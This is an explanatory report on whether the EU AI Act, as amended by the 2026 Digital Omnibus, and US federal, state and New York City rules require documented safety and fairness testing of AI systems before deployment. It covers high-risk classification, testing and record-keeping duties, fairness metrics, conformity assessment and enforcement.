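# Do the EU AI Act and US rules require documented safety and fairness evaluation before AI is deployed?

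## What counts as a documented evaluation before deployment

The European Union and the United States have begun to require some organisations to evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system and document the results before it is deployed. The EU put most of its rules into one statute, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The United States has no equivalent statute. A memorandum from the White House budget office binds federal agencies, some states and cities have their own rules, and older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and particular industries cover some of the rest.

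The answer depends on the system, the organisation and the date. The EU's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, meaning safety-relevant parts of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Those duties are law but do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, puts full application in August 2028.

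| Type of system | Safety test required? | Fairness test required? | Who holds the record | Does the duty apply on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk because of a listed use (hiring, credit scoring, exam marking) | Yes | In part | Provider | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU: high-risk as part of a regulated product (surgical robots, lifts) | Yes | In part | Provider | No, from 2 August 2028 |
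| EU: the most capable general-purpose models ("with systemic risk") | Yes, including simulated attacks | No separate test | Provider | Yes, but models marketed before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU: other general-purpose models | No set test, but most providers must document their testing and its results | No | Provider | Yes, with the same grace period for older models |
| EU: most other AI systems | No | No | Nobody | No such duty exists |
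| US: high-impact AI in federal agencies | Yes, as one of several minimum practices | No separate test | Agency | Yes |
| US: hiring tools in New York City | No | Yes, a yearly bias audit | Employer, which publishes a summary | Yes |
| US: most other private-sector AI | No general federal duty | No general federal duty | Varies | Only where a state or sector rule applies |

EU lawmakers were more definite about safety than about fairness. Under the amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for possible biases and record the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". The Act does not prescribe a measure of fairness or a passing score.

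### Four activities that people call evaluation

Much of the confusion about whether a law "requires testing" comes from using one word for four activities.

- Testing a system means running it on known cases and counting the failures. For high-risk systems, the provider has to fix the metrics and thresholds beforehand.
- An impact assessment is a written analysis of a planned use: whom it will affect, and what could go wrong for them. The Act's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment, has six required parts, including how often the organisation will use the system and what it will do if a harm occurs. None of the six obliges anyone to run the system.
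- An audit of outcomes compares the system's results between groups, usually from records of real decisions. New York City's bias audit is of this kind.
- Certifying conformity means checking the evidence against a list of legal requirements and signing for it. For most listed high-risk uses the provider does this itself, by examining its own documentation.

Suppose a retail chain builds a program that ranks job applications. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The chain's engineers could run the program on 5,000 old applications and count the errors without considering what happens to the people it ranks low. Its lawyers could write a careful paper on who might be harmed without running the program. An auditor could calculate from a year of hiring records that the chain interviewed 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black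 applicants without knowing anything about the software. A compliance officer could match each legal requirement to a document in the file and sign a declaration without running any new tests. Certification is slightly less independent than the other three activities, because the Act requires the file to contain test reports.

### Who must act, and before what

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The retail chain would be both, because it built the program for its own use. A shop that bought the same program would normally be only a deployer, and the vendor would be responsible for the testing.

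In New York City, by contrast, the employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure that a bias audit has taken place, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The vendor may still commission an audit from an independent auditor and pass the results to its customers.

"Before deployment" also refers to different dates in different laws. In the EU, placing on the market means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use there, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own purposes. High-risk systems must be tested before either event. A vendor places a product on the market once, but 500 employers may then start using it on different days, each with its own applicants. Some deployers must also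 complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system.

American rules mostly apply to the use of AI. In New York City, an employer may not use a hiring tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. The federal memorandum covers systems that agencies already run as well as new ones. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that an agency that does not follow the minimum practices must stop using the system until it does. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, roughly federal uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

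New York City's audit must be done before an employer uses a tool, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to work from historical data, which exist only if somebody has already used the tool on real candidates. An employer that is new to a tool can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data or test data. For most customers, the audit therefore measures the tool's results for other employers' applicants.

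The rules differ just as much on what makes an evaluation "documented". An EU provider will have to keep a technical file that includes test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must keep the file for ten years and hand it over when an authority makes a reasoned request, but it need not publish it. Under these provisions, only the authorities and any body that certifies the system have a right to read the file. New York already requires an employer to publish a summary on its website before using the tool and to leave it there for at least six months after the last use.

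### Safety and fairness as numbers

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the probability can be estimated by counting. Software that sorts emergency calls, for example, is on the high-risk list. Suppose a provider decides in advance that its program may mark at most 1% of urgent calls as non-urgent. It tests the program on 1,000 urgent calls and finds 8 misses, a rate of 0.8%, so the program passes. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.6%, and the provider would need to test many more calls to be confident that the rate is under 1%.

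That figure applies to the intended purpose, the use the provider has specified. The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. For instance, dispatchers might rely on the program for calls in a language it handles poorly, where the miss rate might be 6%. A single failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the test conditions. The Act sets no numerical limit for either case. Thresholds must be appropriate to the intended purpose, and the provider initially judges what is appropriate.

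Fairness measures compare rates between groups. The simplest rate is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets through. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. In one of the worked examples in the city's rule, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, but 52.2% of white men and 42.0% of Black men. The rule requires auditors to look at combinations of sex and ethnicity, as well as each one alone, because the overall rates for men and women don't show gaps like this. Auditors then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio".

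Error rates compare how often a tool makes mistakes for each group. In hiring, the two that matter are the share of qualified people the tool rejects and the share of unqualified people it accepts. These are harder to calculate than selection rates, which need only a headcount. The employer has to know who was qualified, and seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done. New York City requires selection rates or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group scoring above the median. EU providers will have to document a system's accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used, which is closer to an error rate.

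The two kinds of measure can disagree about the same tool, and the reason is arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *a* the share of qualified people whom the tool accepts, and *b* the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. Then:

selection rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

If 60 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, and 30 of 100 from group B are, a tool that accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups has identical error rates for each. But it selects 58 people from A (54 qualified and 4 not) and 34 from B (27 qualified and 7 not). The 24-point gap equals the difference between the groups' qualified shares (0.3) times the difference between the acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified people (0.8). It disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the tool cannot tell qualified people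 from unqualified ones.

Selecting 46 people from each group would make the selection rates match but the error rates differ. Group A has 60 qualified applicants, so at least 14 of them would be rejected, and group B has only 30, so at least 16 unqualified people would be selected.

Which result is fairer depends on why *q* differs between the groups. If past managers marked members of group B down unfairly, the label "qualified" is biased, and equal error rates preserve that bias. If the job needs a licence that fewer people in B hold, equal selection rates mean turning away licence-holders from A. When a rule requires fairness testing but doesn't specify a measure, whoever runs the test chooses one.

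### Proof before sale and liability after harm

The EU and US rules differ so much partly because they come from different legal traditions. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as essentially product-safety law, which the EU has long applied to toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this approach, lawmakers set the requirements, and the manufacturer shows that its product meets them, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark before selling it. Importers must check that it has done so. The manufacturer has to produce this evidence even if no one has been harmed.

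The provider has to test a product before it knows who its customers will be. This works for a lift cable, which will hold or fail in much the same way in any building. It is less clear that it works for discrimination, because a hiring tool may treat applicants evenly at one firm and unevenly at another with a different pool of candidates. The impact assessment at first use partly addresses this problem, though a private employer like the retail chain would usually not have to do one.

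US law mostly responds to harm after it occurs. An employer can generally start using a screening program without anyone's permission, but is liable if the program discriminates. Illinois, for example, amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The amendment also added notice duties, but a prohibition of this kind does not require testing. Consumer law similarly relies on action against companies that have misled people or treated them unfairly. Sector law is more mixed, and the Food and Drug Administration does review many medical devices before sale. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and cities working out their own rules in the absence of comprehensive national legislation.

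Liability gives a company a reason to test for problems before a claimant finds them, but it does not specify what to measure or which records to keep. It may even discourage record-keeping, because a written test that shows a gap between groups could later become evidence against the company.

New York City's law falls between the two traditions. It prohibits the use of a hiring tool before it has been audited, but according to the department's official answers, it requires no specific action based on the results. An employer whose audit shows a large gap may therefore keep using the tool under this law, though discrimination laws may still prohibit that use.

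Legal texts can show who owes a duty, from what date, what the record must contain and who may ask for it, but not whether the record exists or whether the tests behind it were any good. New York City's rule is detailed enough to include worked tables of selection rates. In December 2025, about two and a half years after enforcement began, the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. There is no compliance with the EU's high-risk duties to observe yet, so any evidence about practice has to come from organisations that are still preparing.

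## What the EU AI Act says must be tested and recorded for high-risk systems

The EU's testing duties apply to a provider only if its system is high-risk, so a company must first determine whether its system qualifies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, so older summaries are out of date on both scope and deadlines.

### Which systems are high-risk

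Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The Omnibus narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify. Lawmakers explained in a recital, one of the non-binding paragraphs at the start of an EU law, that the old definition could have made the high-risk class too broad. They also excluded products from this route if they need an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference.

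The change to the definition of "safety component" is smaller than it looks, because a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. For example, a program that groups lift passengers by destination to shorten queues is meant to optimise performance, but it is still a safety component if a software crash could make the lift move with its doors open. Somebody therefore has to analyse how the program can fail before the manufacturer knows whether the Act requires that analysis.

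The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so hardly any of the Act now applies directly to machinery. The maker of a factory robot with an AI safety function will instead find its duties in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, accuracy and documentation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They should be close to the Act's own requirements, since lawmakers asked for a consistent level of protection.

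Even the products left in Section A may not face all the Act's duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people as well as the Act does, and it can limit the Act's testing, data and documentation requirements in those cases. A maker of medical software can't yet be sure which of these requirements it will have to meet.

The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses are narrower than these headings. For education, the European Commission's overview gives the example of exam scoring. A high-risk system is still high-risk if it has an open-source licence.

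Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a system whose purpose matches none of the listed uses is not high-risk under that annex. The provider decides the purpose, but the Act's definition covers sales material as well as instructions. A vendor that advertises a general chatbot as good at shortlisting job candidates has therefore probably given it a hiring purpose. Splitting a product into modules does not avoid classification either, because the draft guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

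### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a human has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
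- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. The retail chain's program for ranking job applicants almost certainly does this. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout might be exempt.

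Nobody has to approve the exemption. The provider documents its own assessment before marketing the system, registers the system in an EU database and gives the assessment to authorities on request. The Omnibus kept these duties but shortened the database entry. A company can therefore market a system with a listed use without testing it under the Act, if it has explained in writing why the testing duties don't apply. If that explanation is wrong, the company has marketed a high-risk system without the required tests.

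According to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, the Commission issued its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, although they were due by 2 February. They cover only classification, and guidance on the duties themselves was to follow. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, notes that the draft includes examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk.

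### What the provider must test

*Article 9*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act website, requires a risk management system, meaning a documented, repeated process that continues for as long as the AI system exists. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must later add what it learns from systems already in use, and adopt measures against the risks it finds.

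The measures have an order of preference. The provider should design a risk out where that is technically feasible, control what it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who makes that judgement, but in practice the provider makes it before a sale.

Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system. The tests must help the provider choose its measures. They must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider can test at any stage of development and may include real-world trials, but it must test before the system goes on the market or into service.

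The provider must set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, so it can't choose a standard to fit the results. But the Act doesn't require the provider to file the thresholds with anyone beforehand, so an inspector would have to rely on the dates in the provider's own records.

The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold either. The emergency-call program that missed 8 of 1,000 urgent calls would pass if the threshold were a miss rate of at most 1% in the test, but fail if the provider required 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. To pass the stricter version, the program would have to handle 299 urgent calls with no misses (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05), or 473 with one miss. Both versions seem to fit the wording of Article 9, but passing the stricter one is much better evidence of safety.

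Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger people, damage their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it identifies. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If a system is not trained on data, for instance because programmers wrote all its rules by hand, these duties apply only to the testing data.

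It is unclear how hard the provider must look for bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) names three problems in its title that could all occur in the retail chain's old applications. There might be few applicants from one ethnic group, past managers might have marked good applicants from that group as unsuitable, and a postcode might stand in for ethnicity even after the engineers delete the ethnicity column. The Act does not answer two questions that the paper takes from earlier research on the Act and calls pressing: which biases make a model discriminate, and what evidence shows that a provider has tried hard enough to find and correct them.

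Article 13 requires vendors to give customers some of the test results. The instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". An employer that buys a CV-ranking program has no general right to read the vendor's technical file, so it may never see the group figures if the vendor decides they are not appropriate.

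Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, security measures must address attacks specific to AI, such as planting bad examples in the training data or designing inputs that cause the model to make a mistake. A provider that has shown that its system meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can rely on that for cybersecurity. The AI Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy, and choosing a suitable metric can be difficult. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but providers do not have to use any particular one.

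A provider often can't do all of this alone. If the retail chain had built its program on another company's language model, it would need to know how that model behaves and might need access to test it. The amended Article 25, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The supplier of a free, open-source component is exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

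### What the provider must record

The provider must draw up the technical documentation before marketing the system and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, several of which concern testing:

- the testing procedures and the main characteristics of the test data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts";
- test logs, and test reports with dates and signatures;
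- the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used;
- foreseeable sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and of discrimination;
- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system.

The annex calls for "all test reports", so on its face, a provider that tested a program six times can't file only the sixth report. This makes the file more useful to an inspector than a certificate, because it should show which problems the provider found and what it did about them. The file must also record trade-offs in the technical choices, such as accepting slightly lower accuracy to get a smaller gap between groups.

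The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, so a provider that first sells a system in December 2027 must keep its file until December 2037. Small and medium-sized companies may give the same information on a simpler form, which the Commission must design. The Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

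### Does the provider have to test outputs for fairness?

No provision explicitly requires a provider to check a system's decisions for discrimination. Whether the Act still creates such a duty depends on how several provisions are read together, and the answer matters in practice. Suppose the retail chain's old applications include foreign-trained and locally trained people in the right proportions, with reliable labels, but the program misreads dates on foreign diplomas and so credits foreign-trained applicants with too little experience. An analyst who examined only the data might miss the problem, but one who ran the program and compared the rankings would probably notice it.

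On the narrow reading, the duty covers only data sets. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's non-discrimination rules, concludes that Article 10's bias provisions apply to inputs and that the classical fairness metrics, which researchers calculate from outputs, do not apply directly. It cites an argument that lawmakers focused on inputs to address the root cause of bias. Article 15 gives this reading some support. It refers to "possibly biased outputs" only for systems that continue to learn after sale, so the drafters evidently mentioned outputs when they wanted to cover them.

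The narrow reading also creates a practical problem for providers, because one that wanted to avoid output metrics would have to rely on less established techniques. *It's complicated* points out that researchers have paid relatively little attention to methods for finding and correcting bias in inputs, and that the Act does not clearly define these methods.

The wider reading begins with Article 9. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so the provider of a hiring program must identify it and estimate how likely and serious it is. The provider can hardly estimate that risk without examining how the program affects different groups. The provider must then test the program to choose measures for managing the risk.

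Annex IV also suggests that providers must test the system itself for bias, not only its data. It refers to discriminatory "impact", which is an effect on people and can't be measured by examining a data set. The file must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups, which requires running the system. In 2026 lawmakers named bias among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems" that the high-risk requirements address, although they did so in a recital.

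Article 11 makes Annex IV the minimum content of the file that proves compliance with the Act's requirements, and Article 9 requires an analysis of fundamental-rights risks whatever the annex contains. For a hiring program, this makes the objections a provider could raise not very convincing. The provider could argue that Annex IV only lists what goes in the file, so it can't add a test that the requirements themselves leave out. It could also argue that "metrics used" means only the metrics it chose to use, and that the annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

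A better objection rests on Article 9(3), which limits the provider's duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate technical information. The misread diplomas are clearly such a risk, but a gap that appears only because one employer has an unusual pool of applicants may not be. The provider might have no way of finding that gap before sale.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act into benchmarks for the output of large language models. It cites Annex IV's reference to discriminatory impacts and measures a model's tendency to produce biased text. It also separates bias in how a model represents groups from discriminatory behaviour in a concrete application, which limits what the bias scores can prove. A language model may write respectfully about every ethnic group and still rank one group's CVs too low, so the provider of a hiring system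 would need to test the ranking itself.

The wider reading is stronger. If discrimination is a foreseeable risk of a system, its provider probably has to compare the system's outputs between groups before putting it on the market. But this conclusion depends on reading Articles 9 and 11 together with Annex IV, and no court has confirmed it, because the duties don't apply yet. The Commission could settle much of the dispute in its guidance on the requirements.

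Even under the wider reading, the provider chooses the fairness metric, because the Act sets neither a metric nor a pass mark. The closest the Act comes to prescribing a measure is accuracy by group, which can miss a large gap. Suppose a tool assesses 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group are qualified. It accepts all 50 qualified men and 10 unqualified men, but only 40 qualified women and no unqualified women. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups, yet it selects 60 men and 40 women, and all of its mistakes help men or hurt women. The separate item on discriminatory impacts matters because a file that reported only accuracy would not show this disparity.

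Test results are also less reliable for small groups. If only 50 of a provider's 1,000 test cases come from a minority group, the program could make no mistakes on them and still have a true error rate of nearly 6% for that group. The Act requires suitable data but does not set a minimum number of cases per group.

The provider's freedom has limits. It must explain in the file why its performance metrics are appropriate, and an authority can disagree. Discrimination law also applies whatever the file contains. If a provider records that its tool is correct for 91% of men and 84% of women, the Act doesn't automatically bar the tool from the market, but the provider must be able to defend the remaining risk as acceptable.

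### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare outcomes between ethnic groups, a provider needs to know people's ethnicity. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts the use of ethnicity and other "special categories" of data, including religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

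The first draft of the Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for bias detection but gave providers of other systems no such exemption, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The 2024 Act still limited this permission to high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

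A company may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if it can't do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

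These conditions protect applicants but make the tests harder to check. Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop a provider from giving its ethnicity data to an outside auditor. The provider must also delete the data long before the ten years are up, so an inspector in 2035 could read the test report but might not be able to repeat the test. A good written record therefore matters more for fairness tests than for most others.

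For systems outside the high-risk class, Article 4a permits providers to look for bias, but lawmakers added a sentence stating that it "does not create any obligation" to do so. The duty to examine data comes from Article 10, which binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 4a removes a legal obstacle without extending that duty. The recital gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and may shut some groups out. If such a tool isn't high-risk, its provider may now test it for ethnic bias but can lawfully decide not to, and the Act gives a provider that fears the results little reason to test.

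The permission already applies, although the high-risk duties don't yet, because lawmakers wanted providers to be able to prepare. If it meets the conditions, the retail chain could use ethnicity data to test its program today, about a year before it has to examine its data for bias.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus entered into force six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. For systems with a use listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk because of product law, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

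Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to meet these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus recitals, this applies to a whole type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy by then may keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. A CV-ranking program first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be sold unchanged to new employers in 2030 without the required tests or documentation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

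Whether the Act applies to older software that changes often depends largely on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". In the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, that means a change that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to a system from before the deadline, which may never have had a conformity assessment. It is unclear, for example, whether retraining a hiring program on new applications every few months would bring it under the Act.

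Lawmakers said they delayed the requirements because technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had reached much the same conclusion from consultations before proposing the changes in 2025, and also cited a lack of guidance. These problems have eased only slightly. The European Parliament's timeline lists one relevant harmonised standard, published in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

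Providers can still argue that the Act overburdens them, because the Omnibus moved the deadlines but left Annex IV and the testing rules in Article 9 unchanged. A ten-person company with one hiring product will have to run a risk management system, examine its data, test against thresholds it sets itself and keep signed reports for ten years. The simplified form may shorten the paperwork but doesn't reduce the testing.

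Defenders of the Act reply that it sets limits on AI without blocking its development, and the text gives them considerable support. Most AI systems fall outside these duties, providers may choose metrics that suit their products, and manufacturers can include the work in their existing safety procedures. But a provider that sets its own threshold can't be certain that an authority will accept it, and has little to check it against until the remaining standards and guidance appear.

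## Who checks the evidence under EU conformity assessment

The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, but for most listed uses no outside body takes part. A provider that sets its own thresholds therefore usually also decides whether it has met them.

### Three routes

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, the provider's route depends on the system's purpose and on which other laws cover it:

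- If a product law in Section A of Annex I covers the system, such as the law on lifts or medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in that law. This applies even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
- If no such law applies and the system has a listed biometric use, a notified body must assess it under Annex VII. The provider may choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications written by the Commission.
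- For the other seven areas in Annex III, which include employment and education, the provider must use internal control under Annex VI.

The listed biometric uses are identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories and recognising emotions.

The Act requires internal control in those seven areas, so a vendor of hiring software can't get a notified body's certificate under the Act, even to reassure customers. It could pay a consultant to review the software, but the Act gives such a review no special status.

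Under internal control, the provider first checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Annex VI doesn't require any new tests, and it doesn't require the person who checks the documentation to be independent of the people who wrote it.

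### What a notified body can do

A notified body starts from the same material but has more ways to check it. The provider submits its technical documentation and quality procedures, and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. The body can have full access to the training and test data where its work requires it, and may ask for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only as a last resort.

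If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a product. If the system fails, the body must explain why in detail. A provider whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before applying again. Notified bodies must tell each other about the quality-system approvals they refuse, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another. After approval, the body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

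The notified body's access to test data could conflict with Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data. Lawmakers presumably didn't intend to stop the notified body from seeing the data used in a bias test, but the text doesn't resolve the conflict.

For biometric systems, the provider can normally choose any notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority (the public body that inspects such products) acts as the notified body. For police and immigration systems, this will often be the data-protection authority.

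An authority may let a system onto the market for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives. In urgent cases, police may start using a system before requesting permission. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using it immediately and discard its outputs.

### Regulated products do not always need an outside assessor

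A high-risk AI system in a regulated product does not always need an outside assessor. Where a product law lets a manufacturer avoid the outside body by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI. Lawmakers rejected the stricter reading, that every such system needs an outside assessor, in a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. That reading is common and understandable, because an AI component is high-risk under this route only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment.

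The published text of the rewritten Article 43(3) lets a manufacturer use the option only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements. Standards for most of those requirements don't exist yet, so if the duties applied today, a toy maker with a high-risk AI component would probably need an outside assessor even if toy law gave it a choice.

When a notified body assesses a product, it checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary product assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate procedure. The body has most of the Annex VII powers, including access to data and the right to demand more tests. The manufacturer can also add the AI procedures to the quality management system it already runs under product law.

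### The AI Office and biometric systems

The Omnibus added Article 75(1e), which makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for assessing and testing high-risk systems that it supervises and that need a third-party assessment before sale. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the delegation from a body that does the work badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

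This probably covers very few systems. The Office supervises two categories: systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first category excludes regulated products, and most listed uses go through internal control. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a model developer builds on its own model.

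If the same developer built a CV-ranking tool on its model, the AI Office would supervise the tool but wouldn't arrange an assessment before sale, because developers assess hiring tools themselves under internal control. Article 75(1e) changes who organises outside assessments but doesn't require them for any new type of system.

### What the provider signs and what the public can see

After the assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which must state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". The declaration identifies the system, lists any standards the provider used and gives the name and function of the person who signed it. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with data-protection law. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years and gives authorities a copy on request.

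The provider then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number usually means nobody outside the company assessed the system, though few buyers are likely to know this.

Before marketing a system with a listed use, the provider must also register it in an EU database. The entry contains:

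- the provider's name and contact details, and the system's name, status and intended purpose;
- a "basic and concise" description of the system's data and operating logic;
- the countries where it is available;
- a copy of the declaration and of any notified body's certificate;
- the instructions for use.

This list does not include the full test results or the rest of the technical documentation, which the provider need not publish. But the instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy, so the public should be able to find at least a summary figure.

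Only the Commission and certain authorities can read the database's closed section, which covers systems in law enforcement, migration and border control. Providers register critical-infrastructure systems at national level instead of in the database. When a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption, the system's entry names the condition the provider relies on. The Omnibus removed the short summary of the provider's reasons, so an outsider can see that a company considers its hiring tool exempt but can't see the company's reasoning.

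### Who can ask for the file, and what a breach costs

Market surveillance authorities have the widest access. They can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and testing data where these are relevant and necessary for their work. They can read the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

An equality body or another authority that protects fundamental rights must now request the file through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't show whether discrimination has occurred, the body making the request can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. This is one of the few ways somebody outside the company could test a hiring tool under the Act. Everyone who obtains information this way must protect trade secrets, so even an official test doesn't have to lead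 to a public report.

For systems the AI Office supervises, its officials can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The Office may act on a complaint, and it must publish its decisions when it finds a breach.

A provider that breaches its main obligations for a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for small mid-caps, the lower amount applies. The maximum fine for breaching the main obligations is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €180,000 for a small company with a turnover of €6 million.

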